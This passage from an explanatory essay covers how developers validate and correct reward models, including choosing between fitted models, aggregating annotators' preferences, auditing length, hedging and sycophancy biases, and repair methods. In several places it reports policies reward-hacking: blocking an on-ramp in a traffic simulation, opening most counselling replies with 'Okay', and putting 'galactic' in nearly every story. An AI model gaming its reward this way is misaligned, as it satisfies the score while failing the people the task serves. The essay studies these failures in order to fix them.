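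The most direct display may therefore be two versions of an answer that the reward model scores equally, such as the original 20-claim answer next to the version with one false claim and 250 words of padding. The developer should mark the false claim, because a reader who misses it will see only a difference in length. The developer should also include pairs from the extremes of the distribution and make new pairs as training changes the policy's outputs, since the rate may differ for text that the earlier policy never wrote.

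People may understand such pairs and still give corrections that don't help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a study with a robot arm, uses a suitable measure of whether corrections help. It collects corrective demonstrations from people after different kinds of explanation, fits a reward function to each person's demonstrations, and calculates how well the behaviour selected by that function scores on the true reward. Opinions about written answers have no true reward to compare against, so a developer would need to ask people whether they accept the corrected model's choices.

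## Whether a person's considered approval validates a model

A developer who asks people whether they accept a model's choices has to decide how strongly a "yes" supports the model. A forecaster can wait and see whether it rains, but nobody can look up whether a point of accuracy is worth 60 words to a particular client. Analysts have this problem with every utility function they build, so they use several tests that don't require knowing the right answer.

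### Tests without an answer key

In the most direct test, the client makes holistic choices between options that were not used to build the model, and the analyst counts how often the model ranks the chosen option first. A low count can reveal a missing attribute or a badly wrong weight. But a model that reproduces a bias in people's choices, such as the prominence effect, will score higher on this test than one that corrects it.

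Analysts can also elicit weights by two methods and correlate the resulting scores, but the correlation can be high even when the methods imply very different trade-offs. For example, one method might give accuracy and length weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other 0.5 each. If accuracy ranges from 60 to 100 per cent and length from 800 words (worst) to 200 (best), a point of accuracy is worth 60 words under the first set of weights and 15 under the second. If the attribute scores are independent and have equal variance across the answers, the two sets of overall scores still correlate at 0.86. If accurate answers tend to be long, so that the attribute scores correlate at −0.5, the overall scores correlate at 0.69. Analysts checking whether two methods agree should therefore compare the exchange rates between attributes as well.

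Researchers can test an elicitation method by teaching people a set of weights, letting them practise, and then checking whether the method recovers those weights. If it does, the method can measure weights people already have, but we learn little about how it affects someone who is still forming a view.

Another test is whether the client gives the same answers to the same questions days or weeks later. Some inconsistency is normal, and it limits how well any model can do. Suppose a client gives their usual answer to each question nine times in ten. Two independent answers to the same question will match only 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always gives the usual answer will match the client 90 per cent of the time. A model can therefore predict a client better than the client's own earlier answers do. But a stable answer can still be a bad one, since someone who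 ignores an attribute's range may ignore it every time.

In 1984 Phillips proposed a different standard. He called a model requisite when it was sufficient to resolve the problem at hand, and considered it finished when further work yielded no new insight. By that standard, Wilmot's model was finished when he told Phillips to close the computer. This standard suits a single decision, after which nobody needs the model. But a tired client also stops having new insights, and a reward model keeps scoring outputs that nobody had seen when the work stopped.

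### Choosing between two models of oneself

The fullest test of people judging fitted models of themselves took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that feed people. Staff chose which organisation received each donation, often by convenience, and a fifth of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019, *WeBuildAI*) spent a year helping donors, recipients, volunteers and staff design an algorithm that would recommend recipients.

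Each participant first answered 40 to 50 comparisons between two imaginary recipients, described by eight factors such as travel time, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted an additive model to each person's answers, using a method closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. In a later session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to the same factors, then tried the rules on a few comparisons and adjusted them. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the researchers could refit their models.

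Fifteen people answered 50 new comparisons as a test, then chose between their two models, the fitted model and the rule they had written. A researcher labeled the models "Model X" and "Model Y", drew both as graphs on the same scale, and introduced both as the participant's own creations. The researcher and the participant went through every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answer, and the researcher worked out on paper how each model had scored the recipients. The researcher revealed which model was which only after the participant had chosen. Ten people chose the fitted model and five chose the rule they had written.

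For the 14 participants with complete test answers, the fitted models matched 83 per cent of choices on average and the written rules 78 per cent. The fitted model was more accurate for ten people and the rule for three, with one tie. The comparison somewhat favoured the fitted models, because they had learned from questions in the same format as the test. Many participants had also updated their fitted model after writing their rule, so it was closer to their current thinking. The ten-to-five result is therefore only weak evidence that comparing cases is the better method, but it is better evidence that people without a technical background can examine a fitted model and find something specific to object to. Some of those who chose their own rule complained that the fitted model had learned patterns they disagreed with, such as giving steadily more points to larger organisations.

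One participant, who directed a shelter and food pantry, rejected a fitted model that matched 90 per cent of his test choices in favour of a rule that matched 76 per cent. He thought that a policy should come from principles, and he trusted neither his case-by-case answers nor a model built from them. From his point of view, the 12 choices in 50 that broke his rule might be mistakes. An accuracy score can't show whether they were, because it is calculated by treating his choices as correct. It would be more informative to have him review those 12 cases. He would have good grounds for keeping the rule if he accepted its decision in each one, but if he kept siding with his original choices, his principles would be incomplete.

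A member of the charity's staff expressed different priorities depending on the method. Comparing cases made her think of daily operations, and her fitted model gave heavy weight to travel time. When she wrote a rule, she thought about ideals and emphasised income and poverty. The two models matched 92 and 86 per cent of her test choices, so both were accurate despite having quite different priorities. She chose the fitted model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice, although she liked how the rule made her think beyond operations.

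Her approval is hard to interpret. The researchers had asked which model best represented her thinking, and she may have picked the one that described how she already made decisions. But the charity wanted an algorithm partly because decisions made that way had distributed food unevenly. A person can agree that a model accurately describes their decisions and still not want a system to act on it, so a developer should ask about each separately.

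### Shift workers and kidney patients

Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, gave 25 shift workers a similar choice between weights they had stated and weights a computer had estimated from their answers to comparisons. The workers first rated the importance of features of a work schedule, such as total hours and having the same days each week, then answered about 28 comparisons between schedules. They did the same for fairness rules about which colleague should get a shift. Fifteen chose the learned weights for schedules, and 21 chose them for fairness between colleagues.

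In cross-validation, which tests a model on answers left out of the fit, the learned schedule models predicted only 56 per cent of choices correctly on average, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The fairness models reached 84 per cent. The workers paid more attention to whether the weights looked right than to the accuracy figures, so a majority accepted schedule models even though such models were, on average, barely better than chance. Some of the 15 may have had better models than the average, but the result is still a reason not to rely on approval alone when the display consists of weights.

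One worker said at first that she cared most about total hours. The learned weights ranked working only on weekdays first and total hours second from last. She agreed with this ranking and felt that the comparisons had shown her what mattered to her. That may be true, or she may have accepted the ranking because it came from her own answers. Asking her to choose between a few new schedules a week later would help show which.

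Researchers who study kidney allocation have tested stability more thoroughly. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), 289 people each judged all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles on a single occasion. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to complete up to five sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients, six of which appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, responses to a repeated comparison changed about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

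The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (rank correlation −0.12). People whose answers were less stable also tended to have less stable models. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for models trained on answers from the 153 people who were less stable than the median on both measures than for models trained on answers from the 147 who were more stable on both.

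Some participants relied on fewer factors in later sessions. They may have been tired and fallen back on whatever mattered most, in which case a developer should trust their early answers. Or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and also need to learn people's reasons.

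### Reward models built from a conversation

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) collects reasons by having a language model interview each person. In the first study, 21 people defined respectful behaviour for a simulated agent that picks apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. Each participant watched a few varied examples and explained whether the agent had been respectful. The language model then guessed what these judgements were based on and suggested other considerations, such as whether the agent picked up litter. The participant responded and could go back and revise the earlier explanations. Finally, the system asked about an example it was unsure how to classify.

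The reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation and judges new examples as that person would. The researchers compared it with a baseline that used the person's explanations without the reflective exchange. In the apple study, the reflective version had a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent and the baseline 59. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would score 50. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and ordinary accuracy was 65 per cent with reflection and 53 without.

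The gains of 9 and 12 percentage points are hard to attribute to a better understanding of what people originally wanted. Participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, while the baseline used only what they had said before reflecting (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*). If the interviewer persuades someone that picking up litter is respectful, both the conversation and the test labels will reflect the new view, and the baseline will lose points for representing the old one. Labels collected before the conversation, and again some days after it, would help separate better communication from persuasion.

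The reflective version also had more information from each person. A fairer baseline would let people spend the same time explaining more examples. Each person's score came from only 20 test examples, so the estimates are imprecise. In the car study, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain ran from 4 to 27 points.

Even the models that scored better made many mistakes. In the car study, a small neural network fitted to 30 of each person's labels reached 79 per cent accuracy, well above the reflective version, which was given only six labelled examples. In the apple study, a similar network reached only 59 per cent. The conversation was therefore most useful where people's definitions were complicated and labels were scarce. The researchers didn't train an agent on any of these reward models, and they didn't ask participants to inspect the finished model's outputs and accept or reject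 them.

### The argument from reflection

The case for giving considered approval more weight than raw choices has three premises:

1. A reward model should represent what people want, and their choices matter as evidence of that.
2. When a person's quick choices conflict with their considered judgement, the considered judgement is the better guide to what they want.
3. Showing a person what a model implies, and letting them revise it, produces a considered judgement.
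4. A model that a person has approved in this way therefore deserves more authority than one fitted to their raw choices.

A developer who only wants to predict clicks could reject the first premise, but it is harder to reject when the model will be used to train a policy, because the policy will learn to do whatever the model rewards. The second premise is plausible because a considered judgement usually draws on more cases and information. It also fits the finding that people who see their contradictory choices often revise them. The third premise is the most doubtful, since a procedure that looks like reflection may produce something else.

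Several participants in the apple study changed their definition of respect after the system proposed considerations they had not mentioned. A different interviewer might have led them to a different definition. But people overlook many of their own objectives, so a prompt can remind them of something they do care about, and at least one participant heard the suggestions and kept their original view. A developer can measure the interviewer's influence by randomly assigning people different suggestions. If their final models follow the suggestions closely, the interviewer has largely determined the result. This check is more important with an AI interviewer, because the same prompt could push thousands of people in the same direction.

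People can fail to notice when someone replaces their choice with another, which is called choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per participant, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected response under a heading that presented it as their choice. Participants did not report 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant chose a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped response, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as specific and accurate.

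People who defend an answer they rejected might also approve a model that isn't theirs. But Wu's participants could no longer see the response they had chosen, and had no reason to distrust what the page showed them. The food charity's researchers showed people their original choices alongside the models' decisions, which should make errors easier to catch. As a stronger safeguard, a developer could show each person a decoy, a model fitted to somebody else's answers but described as their own, and measure how often people approve it. If people accept decoys nearly as often as their own models, their approval is very weak evidence that a model fits them. Neither study in which people chose between models included a decoy.

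People may rationalise a choice by giving reasons that did not cause it. Wu recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position. A model built from such explanations would describe a preference that never affected the choice.

A defender of reflection can accept that people may explain their past choices wrongly, because endorsing a rule means saying how the system should decide from now on. Someone who prefers the stockings on the right, for example, probably wouldn't want position to count. This reply works only if the person is willing to live with the rule in new cases, so a developer should test the rule on examples the person did not have in mind when explaining it. If the person keeps overriding it, their endorsement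 shows little more than that the explanation sounded good to them.

By the end of a long session, tired people may approve a model so that they can leave. Spreading the work over several days helps, as does asking for approval at the start of a session. But longer deliberation isn't always better. In the kidney study, people who took more time over the repeated comparisons gave somewhat less stable answers, even after the researchers allowed for how difficult each comparison was. This doesn't show that thinking longer caused the instability, since people may also slow down when they are unsure, but it does suggest that developers shouldn't use time spent to measure how considered an approval is.

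Explaining a judgement can also leave out what made it good. One volunteer at the food charity said that writing scoring rules felt "robotic", and a participant in the car study decided several hard cases by "vibes". An experienced person may respond to something real that they can't put into words, which casts doubt on the second premise as well as the third.

The usual remedy is to alternate between rules and cases. One volunteer found that he had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. When he wrote his rule, he decided that size should not matter, then used new comparisons to check whether he could apply that consistently. Alternating in this way can reveal conflicts between a rule and intuition, but it doesn't show which to trust if they persist. That depends on what the intuition is based on. A nurse's unease about a reassuring medical answer may reflect years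 of experience, whereas a dispatcher may simply think first of the organisation that received food last week.

With these checks, the argument gives good reason to prefer a person's considered view on the cases and exchanges they have examined. That reason weakens as the model is applied to less similar cases, because the person has approved neither those cases nor the rule the model uses to extend their judgement. This limits how long a single approval stays valid during training.

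### Thousands of annotators and one reward model

The argument concerns one person and a model of that person's preferences. A reward model fitted to thousands of annotators' labels may not match any single annotator's preferences, so we can't expect annotators to recognise their own preferences in it. They can judge whether the model is an acceptable compromise, but that is different from judging whether it describes them accurately.

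The food charity kept the two judgements separate. Each participant first settled on a model of their own views, and the models then voted on every donation by the Borda rule. Each model ranks the possible recipients and gives each one a point for every recipient ranked below it. The recipient with the most points wins. Nearly everyone thought some groups should have more votes than others. Averaging their proposals gave staff 46 per cent of the voting power, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

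In a simulation on five months of past donations, the combined algorithm spread food more evenly than the staff had, without making journeys longer. Participants generally considered it fair, although one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff put on poverty and access to food. The people who ate the food had no vote and were represented by staff at the recipient organisations, partly because the charity didn't have their contact details.

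AI developers must also decide whom to ask. Annotators are the best judges of whether their labels express what they meant. But many of them may never use the finished system, and they have no special right to decide how it treats the people who do. A wider group that includes users and others affected by the outputs should approve the compromise between annotators' preferences. A developer could ask annotators to check models of their own preferences, and ask this wider group to judge the combined model.

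Keeping separate models also avoids a fault that can arise when a developer pools everyone's labels. Suppose every annotator likes an answer to list a source. Three-quarters of them value each extra paragraph of explanation as much as a source, and the rest dislike each extra paragraph as much as they like a source. An answer with one extra paragraph then beats a plain answer by three votes to one. An answer with two extra paragraphs and a source also beats the plain answer by three to one, because one source doesn't make up for two paragraphs the minority dislikes.

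An additive Bradley–Terry model converts odds of three to one into a gap of 1.1. One paragraph must therefore be worth 1.1, and so must two paragraphs plus a source. This makes the source worth −1.1, so the pooled model penalises sources although every annotator wants them. If the developer instead fits a function to each person, with a source worth 1 in each, and averages the functions, a source is still worth 1 and a paragraph is worth 0.5.

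Adding a comparison on which everyone agrees may not repair the pooled model. Suppose two answers differ only in how fully they cite something, the difference counts as a hundredth of a source, and every annotator prefers the fuller citation. Fitting the model to all three comparisons raises the value of a source only from −1.1 to −0.97, so the model still ranks the answer with the fuller citation lower. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general proof, which also uses two answers that differ by a vanishingly small amount.

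Ge, Halpern and colleagues gave that proof in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They assume that each person ranks answers by an additive formula and that the developer fits one additive formula to all the rankings. They show that the Bradley–Terry fit can violate Pareto optimality, the requirement that the model rank one answer above another whenever everyone does. It can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and an additive formula can produce it. These failures can occur even when every pair of answers appears equally often, and switching from the Bradley–Terry penalty to another common one, such as hinge loss, doesn't prevent them.

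Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both requirements. It builds on Copeland's voting method, which counts how many pairwise majority contests each option wins, and adds a constraint that protects unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for additive reward models that produced fewer violations of both requirements than the Bradley–Terry fit, on both real and synthetic preferences. Extending the algorithm to non-additive reward models remains an open problem.

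A neural reward model is less restricted than an additive formula. If it could give every answer any score, and had enough labels on every pair, its ranking would follow the Borda rule, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes. Borda always respects unanimous preferences but can overrule a majority. Suppose three annotators rank answers A, B, C in that order and two rank them B, C, A. A gets six points, B seven and C two, so B wins although three of the five prefer A to B. Some people would call this a fault, while others would call B the better compromise because nobody ranks it last. Real reward models fall between the additive formula and complete freedom, and the theorem doesn't show how often they go against a unanimous preference.

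Separate models for each person are hard to combine. Averaging their utility functions requires a common scale, but the difference between the worst and best outcomes may matter far more to one person than to another. A Borda count avoids this problem by using only rankings, but it gives a slight preference as much weight as a strong one. Each model also needs enough data from one person. At 40 to 50 comparisons each, 10,000 annotators would have to supply 400,000 to 500,000 labels. An additive formula with eight factors would also miss much of what matters in written answers.

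Fitting a separate model for each person is most worthwhile when people's judgments differ. In the apple study, a network trained on all 21 participants' labels scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing, while networks trained on each person's labels averaged 59 per cent. In the car study, where people agreed more, the pooled network reached 77 per cent and the individual ones 79. A developer could fit separate models for a few hundred annotators and look for exchanges on which nearly all of those models agree with each other but the pooled reward model disagrees. A compromise between annotators can't explain the pooled model's answer in those cases.

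## Correcting a reward model once a fault is found

When the client in the earlier examples objects that the fitted model rewards padding, an analyst can enter a new weight and show her the result. A neural reward model has no single weight for padding, so a developer has to change the labels, the network's internal workings or the reward computed from its scores. The best choice depends on the fault, and audits show current reward models have several faults at once.

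### Biases in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were recent models near the top of a public leaderboard, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model built on the language model DeBERTa.

To measure length bias, they gave each reward model a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which came in a short version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. Padding should not have changed how often the correct solution scored higher. In other tests they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer, moved the correct option around a multiple-choice list, or had the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right. They also checked whether scores rose or fell with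 how typical a text was of one language model.

| Test | Effect across the five models | After removing one or more internal directions |
|---|---|---|
| Pad the correct solution | Accuracy 7.5 to 25 points lower in the four newer models, 34 points higher in DeBERTa | Between 6 points lower and 1 higher |
| Hedge the correct answer | Accuracy 9 to 31 points lower | Between 2 points lower and 4 higher |
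| Move the correct option | Standard deviation of accuracy across positions of 1 to 28 points | Significantly less variation in three models |
| User suggests a wrong answer | Reward model sides with the user 24 to 63 per cent of the time | Mixed, with less agreement when the user is right |
| Text typical of one language model | Correlation with the score of about 0.1 on average, and up to 0.37 | Judged too complex for this repair |

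DeBERTa had the familiar bias towards long answers. The newer models, which their developers had trained not to reward length, were biased towards short ones. The Allen Institute's model picked the correct solution 81 per cent of the time when that solution was short and 56 per cent when it was long. A client who dislikes padding may want some penalty for length. But at 60 words per point of accuracy, 300 extra words offset only five points, which hardly justifies preferring a wrong solution.

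### Changing one coefficient

In the two-coefficient model, 400 words of padding added 0.4 to the score, and the padded answer won about 60 per cent of comparisons at equal accuracy. A point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the score, and the client values it as much as saving 60 words. The analyst therefore replaces the length coefficient of 0.001 with −0.05/60, or about −0.00083. The padding now subtracts 0.33, and the padded answer wins about 42 per cent of comparisons.

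The edit takes a moment, and anyone can check it. Repairs to a neural reward model are less direct.

### Changing the labels and refitting

Suppose 1,000 of the original labels compare a plain answer with the same answer plus 400 words of padding, and the padded answer won 600 times. To bring the win rate down to 42 per cent, the developer could ask the annotators to relabel these pairs, which would work if they reversed about 180 of those wins. Or the developer could add about 430 new pairs in which the padded answer loses.

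Adding 1,000 such pairs instead would bring the rate down to 30 per cent. If the coefficient on accuracy stayed the same, a point of accuracy would then be worth only as much as saving 24 words. The number of added pairs therefore determines the trade-off between accuracy and length, and a developer who picks a round number sets that trade-off without consulting anyone. This is one way a reward model could come to penalise length too heavily.

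Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried adding pairs on a larger scale. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more technical, more flattering, vaguer or more like a list. For each of these features, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models and language-model judges they tested disagreed with the majority 39.4 per cent of the time. After the researchers trained the reward models further on added pairs in which the rewritten answer was labelled worse, disagreement fell to 32.5 per cent. The average difference between how often models and people chose the rewritten answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on a general benchmark stayed about the same.

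Making the rewritten answer lose every time is a crude rule, because people sometimes prefer it. Reward models disagreed with people about lists in only about 15 per cent of cases, so people mostly shared the models' strong preference for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues say that a model should choose rewritten answers about as often as people do. A developer could construct the new data so that the rewritten answer wins in the same proportion of pairs as it did with human judges.

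### Changing a weight inside the network

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that has weights to change. It passes the network's internal activity through a sparse autoencoder, and the score is a weighted sum of the resulting features:

r = Σ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. The formula looks much like an analyst's additive formula, except that the features come from training and a language model names them afterwards. Changing wᵢ does not affect the score of an answer in which feature i is inactive.

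The researchers found the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety-related requests rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. The design did not seem to reduce accuracy. Their best model scored 73.6 on a general benchmark, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model from the Skywork family.

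However, a feature's name can be misleading. The language model named one feature "Ethical considerations", but one text that activated it was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Someone who increased the feature's weight to encourage ethical answers might train a policy to end every answer with a stock phrase. Some pairs can also reverse order without changing the distribution. Nobody derived the constant from a client's answer to a trade-off question.

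### Removing a direction

The repair that Fein and colleagues tested works on ordinary reward models. Let h be the list of numbers that represents an answer just before the network's final step. The researchers averaged these lists for padded correct solutions, did the same for short ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction, p, that roughly represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from every answer:

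h′ = h − (p·h)p

p·h measures how far an answer lies along the verbosity direction p. If each unit along p adds 0.2 to the score, the correction subtracts 0.6 from an answer with p·h = 3 and 0.2 from one with p·h = 1. This in effect sets the weight on verbosity to zero, even though the network has no labelled weight for it.

The client may not want a coefficient of zero on length. With that coefficient, the padded answer in the example would win 50 per cent of the time, not 42, and padding would not lower a policy's reward. The developer would still have to add the client's penalty on length.

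As the table shows, the method largely removed the effects of padding and hedging. But the repair for hedging also weakened a preference worth keeping. On mathematics questions it could answer, one Skywork model had always scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one, but after the repair it did so only 60 per cent of the time. On questions it got wrong, the share of cases in which it scored the direct answer higher fell from 100 to 51 per cent. Tone now had nearly no effect on which answer scored higher, which is better than always rewarding confidence. But the reader in the earlier example wanted confidence to count in favour of correct answers and against wrong ones.

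Agreement with the user causes a similar problem. On one benchmark, the repair reduced a Skywork model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. It also reduced agreement with correct suggestions, on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. The network seems to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so removing one also removes the other. In decision analysis terms, the value of agreement depends on whether the user is right, which a single weight cannot represent.

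General accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent after the length repair. The statistical test ruled out a loss of more than five points, but five points is about the spread across the top five models on the leaderboard.

### Correcting a hand-written reward

Some developers write a reward function by hand and discover its faults when a policy exploits them. In one traffic simulation, the reward was the vehicles' average speed. The policy learned to block the on-ramp with its cars, which kept the motorway fast by keeping other vehicles off it.

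Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward function and add a learned correction. Each round, they train a policy on the current reward, pair its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and ask which behaviour is better. A neural network learns the correction from the answers, and the next round starts from the corrected reward.

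Two rules keep the correction small. It should stay near zero when the hand-written function already ranks a pair correctly. When the function ranks a pair wrongly, the correction should lower the score of the worse behaviour and leave the better one's score unchanged. Suppose a person prefers a plain answer, but the function scores an answer with 400 words of padding 0.4 higher. Adding more than 0.4 to the plain answer's score would fix the order, but could also reward unrelated features of that answer. Subtracting the same amount from the padded answer's score would fix the order by penalising the padding, which the function had overrated.

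The first rule assumes that a correct ranking means correct scores. A formula that wrongly valued a point of accuracy at 120 words would still rank many pairs as the client does, and each of those pairs would count as a reason not to change it. The researchers relax both rules over successive rounds, so later labels may correct such errors.

In four simulations, covering traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a simple gardening game, the method matched or beat every alternative, usually with fewer labels. A computer generated all the labels from a known true reward, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with people's judgements. When the researchers trained policies for longer on the repaired rewards, results held up in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually got worse in the insulin one.

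### Asking people about the part in doubt

A fitted model may be wrong because people's feedback never made clear how they view some attribute. *Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for signs of this in demonstrations where people guide a robot arm carrying a mug. If the mug stays upright in every demonstration, the person presumably cares about that. If the mug's distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been too busy with the mug to think about it. The robot therefore says "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations.

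Twelve people gave corrective demonstrations under three conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted reward improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the attribute to focus on. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched it move. Much of the improvement came from the fitting. The researchers knew which attribute people had been asked to focus on, so they treated the new demonstrations as strong evidence about that attribute and weak evidence about the others. When they treated all the demonstrations alike, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot named the attribute. The explanations did not significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve participants preferred them.

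A developer could do the same by asking annotators for comparisons that focus on length and recording that instruction with each label. An annotator who is thinking about length may overlook a false claim, so the label should count as weaker evidence about accuracy.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, have a person correct a robot by moving the objects around it instead of its arm. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup beside the laptop, so the correction doesn't show which object mattered. Instead, the robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable, so only the moved object can explain the change. When a laptop and a cup stood side by side, none of the models they tested learned from arm corrections that the laptop was the problem, but one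 learned it from moved objects. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study.

With written answers, an annotator could keep the answer fixed and edit the request. If the annotator finds a 600-word answer too long for a quick factual question but acceptable when the request asks for an explanation, they object to length only when the reader wants something brief. Neither of the two robot studies tested this with text.

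### When headings keep rewarding the padding

Even with the coefficient corrected to −0.00083 per word, padding can still raise the score if the reward model also rewards headings. Suppose it adds 0.1 for each heading, perhaps because well-organised answers in the labels tended to have them, and padding usually brings one heading per 100 words. Before the correction, 400 words of padding with four headings added 0.8 to the score. Afterwards they still add 0.07, so the padded answer wins about 52 per cent of comparisons with the unpadded one. If the policy starts using a heading every 50 words, the same 400 words add 0.47 with their headings, which is more than the words alone added before the correction.

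The repair would pass an audit that varied length and held headings fixed, because the audit would show the intended 42 per cent. Checking for features that tend to accompany length, as headings do, takes little work. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures formatting biases by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type.

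In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model using a Skywork reward model's score minus a penalty for length. Answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

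The audit by Fein and colleagues suggests an explanation. The same reward model was strongly biased against hedging, and the length penalty also favored cutting hedges, because they add words. In the audit's mathematics test, the reward model also undervalued long correct solutions, so the penalty may have made that error worse.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every test answer, because the policy trained on the repaired model may write different answers. The theorem doesn't show how often tests fail in this way, but the researchers also reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a failure.

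### A shortlist and a search

When a client is choosing between two answers, the correction doesn't have to be very precise. In the earlier sensitivity analysis, the order reversed at a length coefficient of 0.000625, so coefficients of −0.0005 and −0.00083 would rank the answers the same way. The reward for headings wouldn't matter if neither answer had any.

A policy in training generates far more options than a typical decision analysis compares, and the reward model tends to overrate the highest-scoring ones. If five options are equally good and their scores contain random errors, the top-scoring one is overrated by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, compared with about 3.2 for 1,000 options. Reward models' errors also follow patterns, so a policy that finds an overrated phrase when answering one request can reuse it for many others.

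*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tracks this process in a policy that writes replies to people seeking counselling. Psychologists' preferences supplied the labels for the reward model. The policy wrote roughly 100,000 replies during training, and its reward kept rising, but its score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. In a parallel experiment on fiction, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic".

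The researchers then tried to repair the counselling reward model. They made about 15,000 pairs that ranked a good reply above one showing a known exploit, added them to the original 30,000 or so labels, and retrained. Accuracy on held-out labels hardly changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent. When they trained a new policy on the repaired model, the policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, and most of its exploits were new.

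This is one experiment on one reward model, and a different mix of pairs might have worked better. But some of these faults are hard to express as preferences between two replies. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so an annotator has no reason to mark it down. The fault is that most replies begin that way, which neither an annotator nor a reward model can detect by judging one reply at a time.

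### Repeating the correction during training

If a policy keeps finding new faults, the developer can keep correcting them. Baldo and colleagues do this by updating a list of penalties during training, leaving the reward model unchanged. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that seem to earn high rewards, and may add a penalty for one of them. A second language model checks every reply for the listed habits, and each one it finds lowers the reply's reward by 0.5. The system drops a penalty once the policy stops triggering it.

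With these penalties, the counselling policy's benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. The language model that proposed the penalties also graded the benchmark, which could have favoured the method. But a different grader also gave the method a higher final score than training without penalties, 4.05 against 3.59. The method also did better when the researchers used the retrained reward model. These results suggest that, for at least 200 training steps, a developer can correct faults faster than a policy exploits them.

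The language model can't describe a habit until the policy shows it, so penalties can only be added afterward. Some common habits became rarer but never disappeared. The deduction is also the same for every fault, so it penalizes a clichéd opening phrase as much as several questions asked at once, which a distressed person can't easily answer. An analyst would ask the psychologists to weight each fault separately.

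Nobody asked them whether the listed habits were faults, either. The counselling run produced only 20 penalties, few enough for a small panel to review while training continued. The panel could reject each penalty, reword it or set its size. This would make the procedure more like an analyst's repeated sessions with a client, but Baldo and colleagues did not test it.

### Checking and recording an edit

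After changing a weight, an analyst reviews judgements the client has already made. Suppose the client prefers the first answer in each of these pairs. The table gives the first answer's score minus the second's.

| First answer | Second answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
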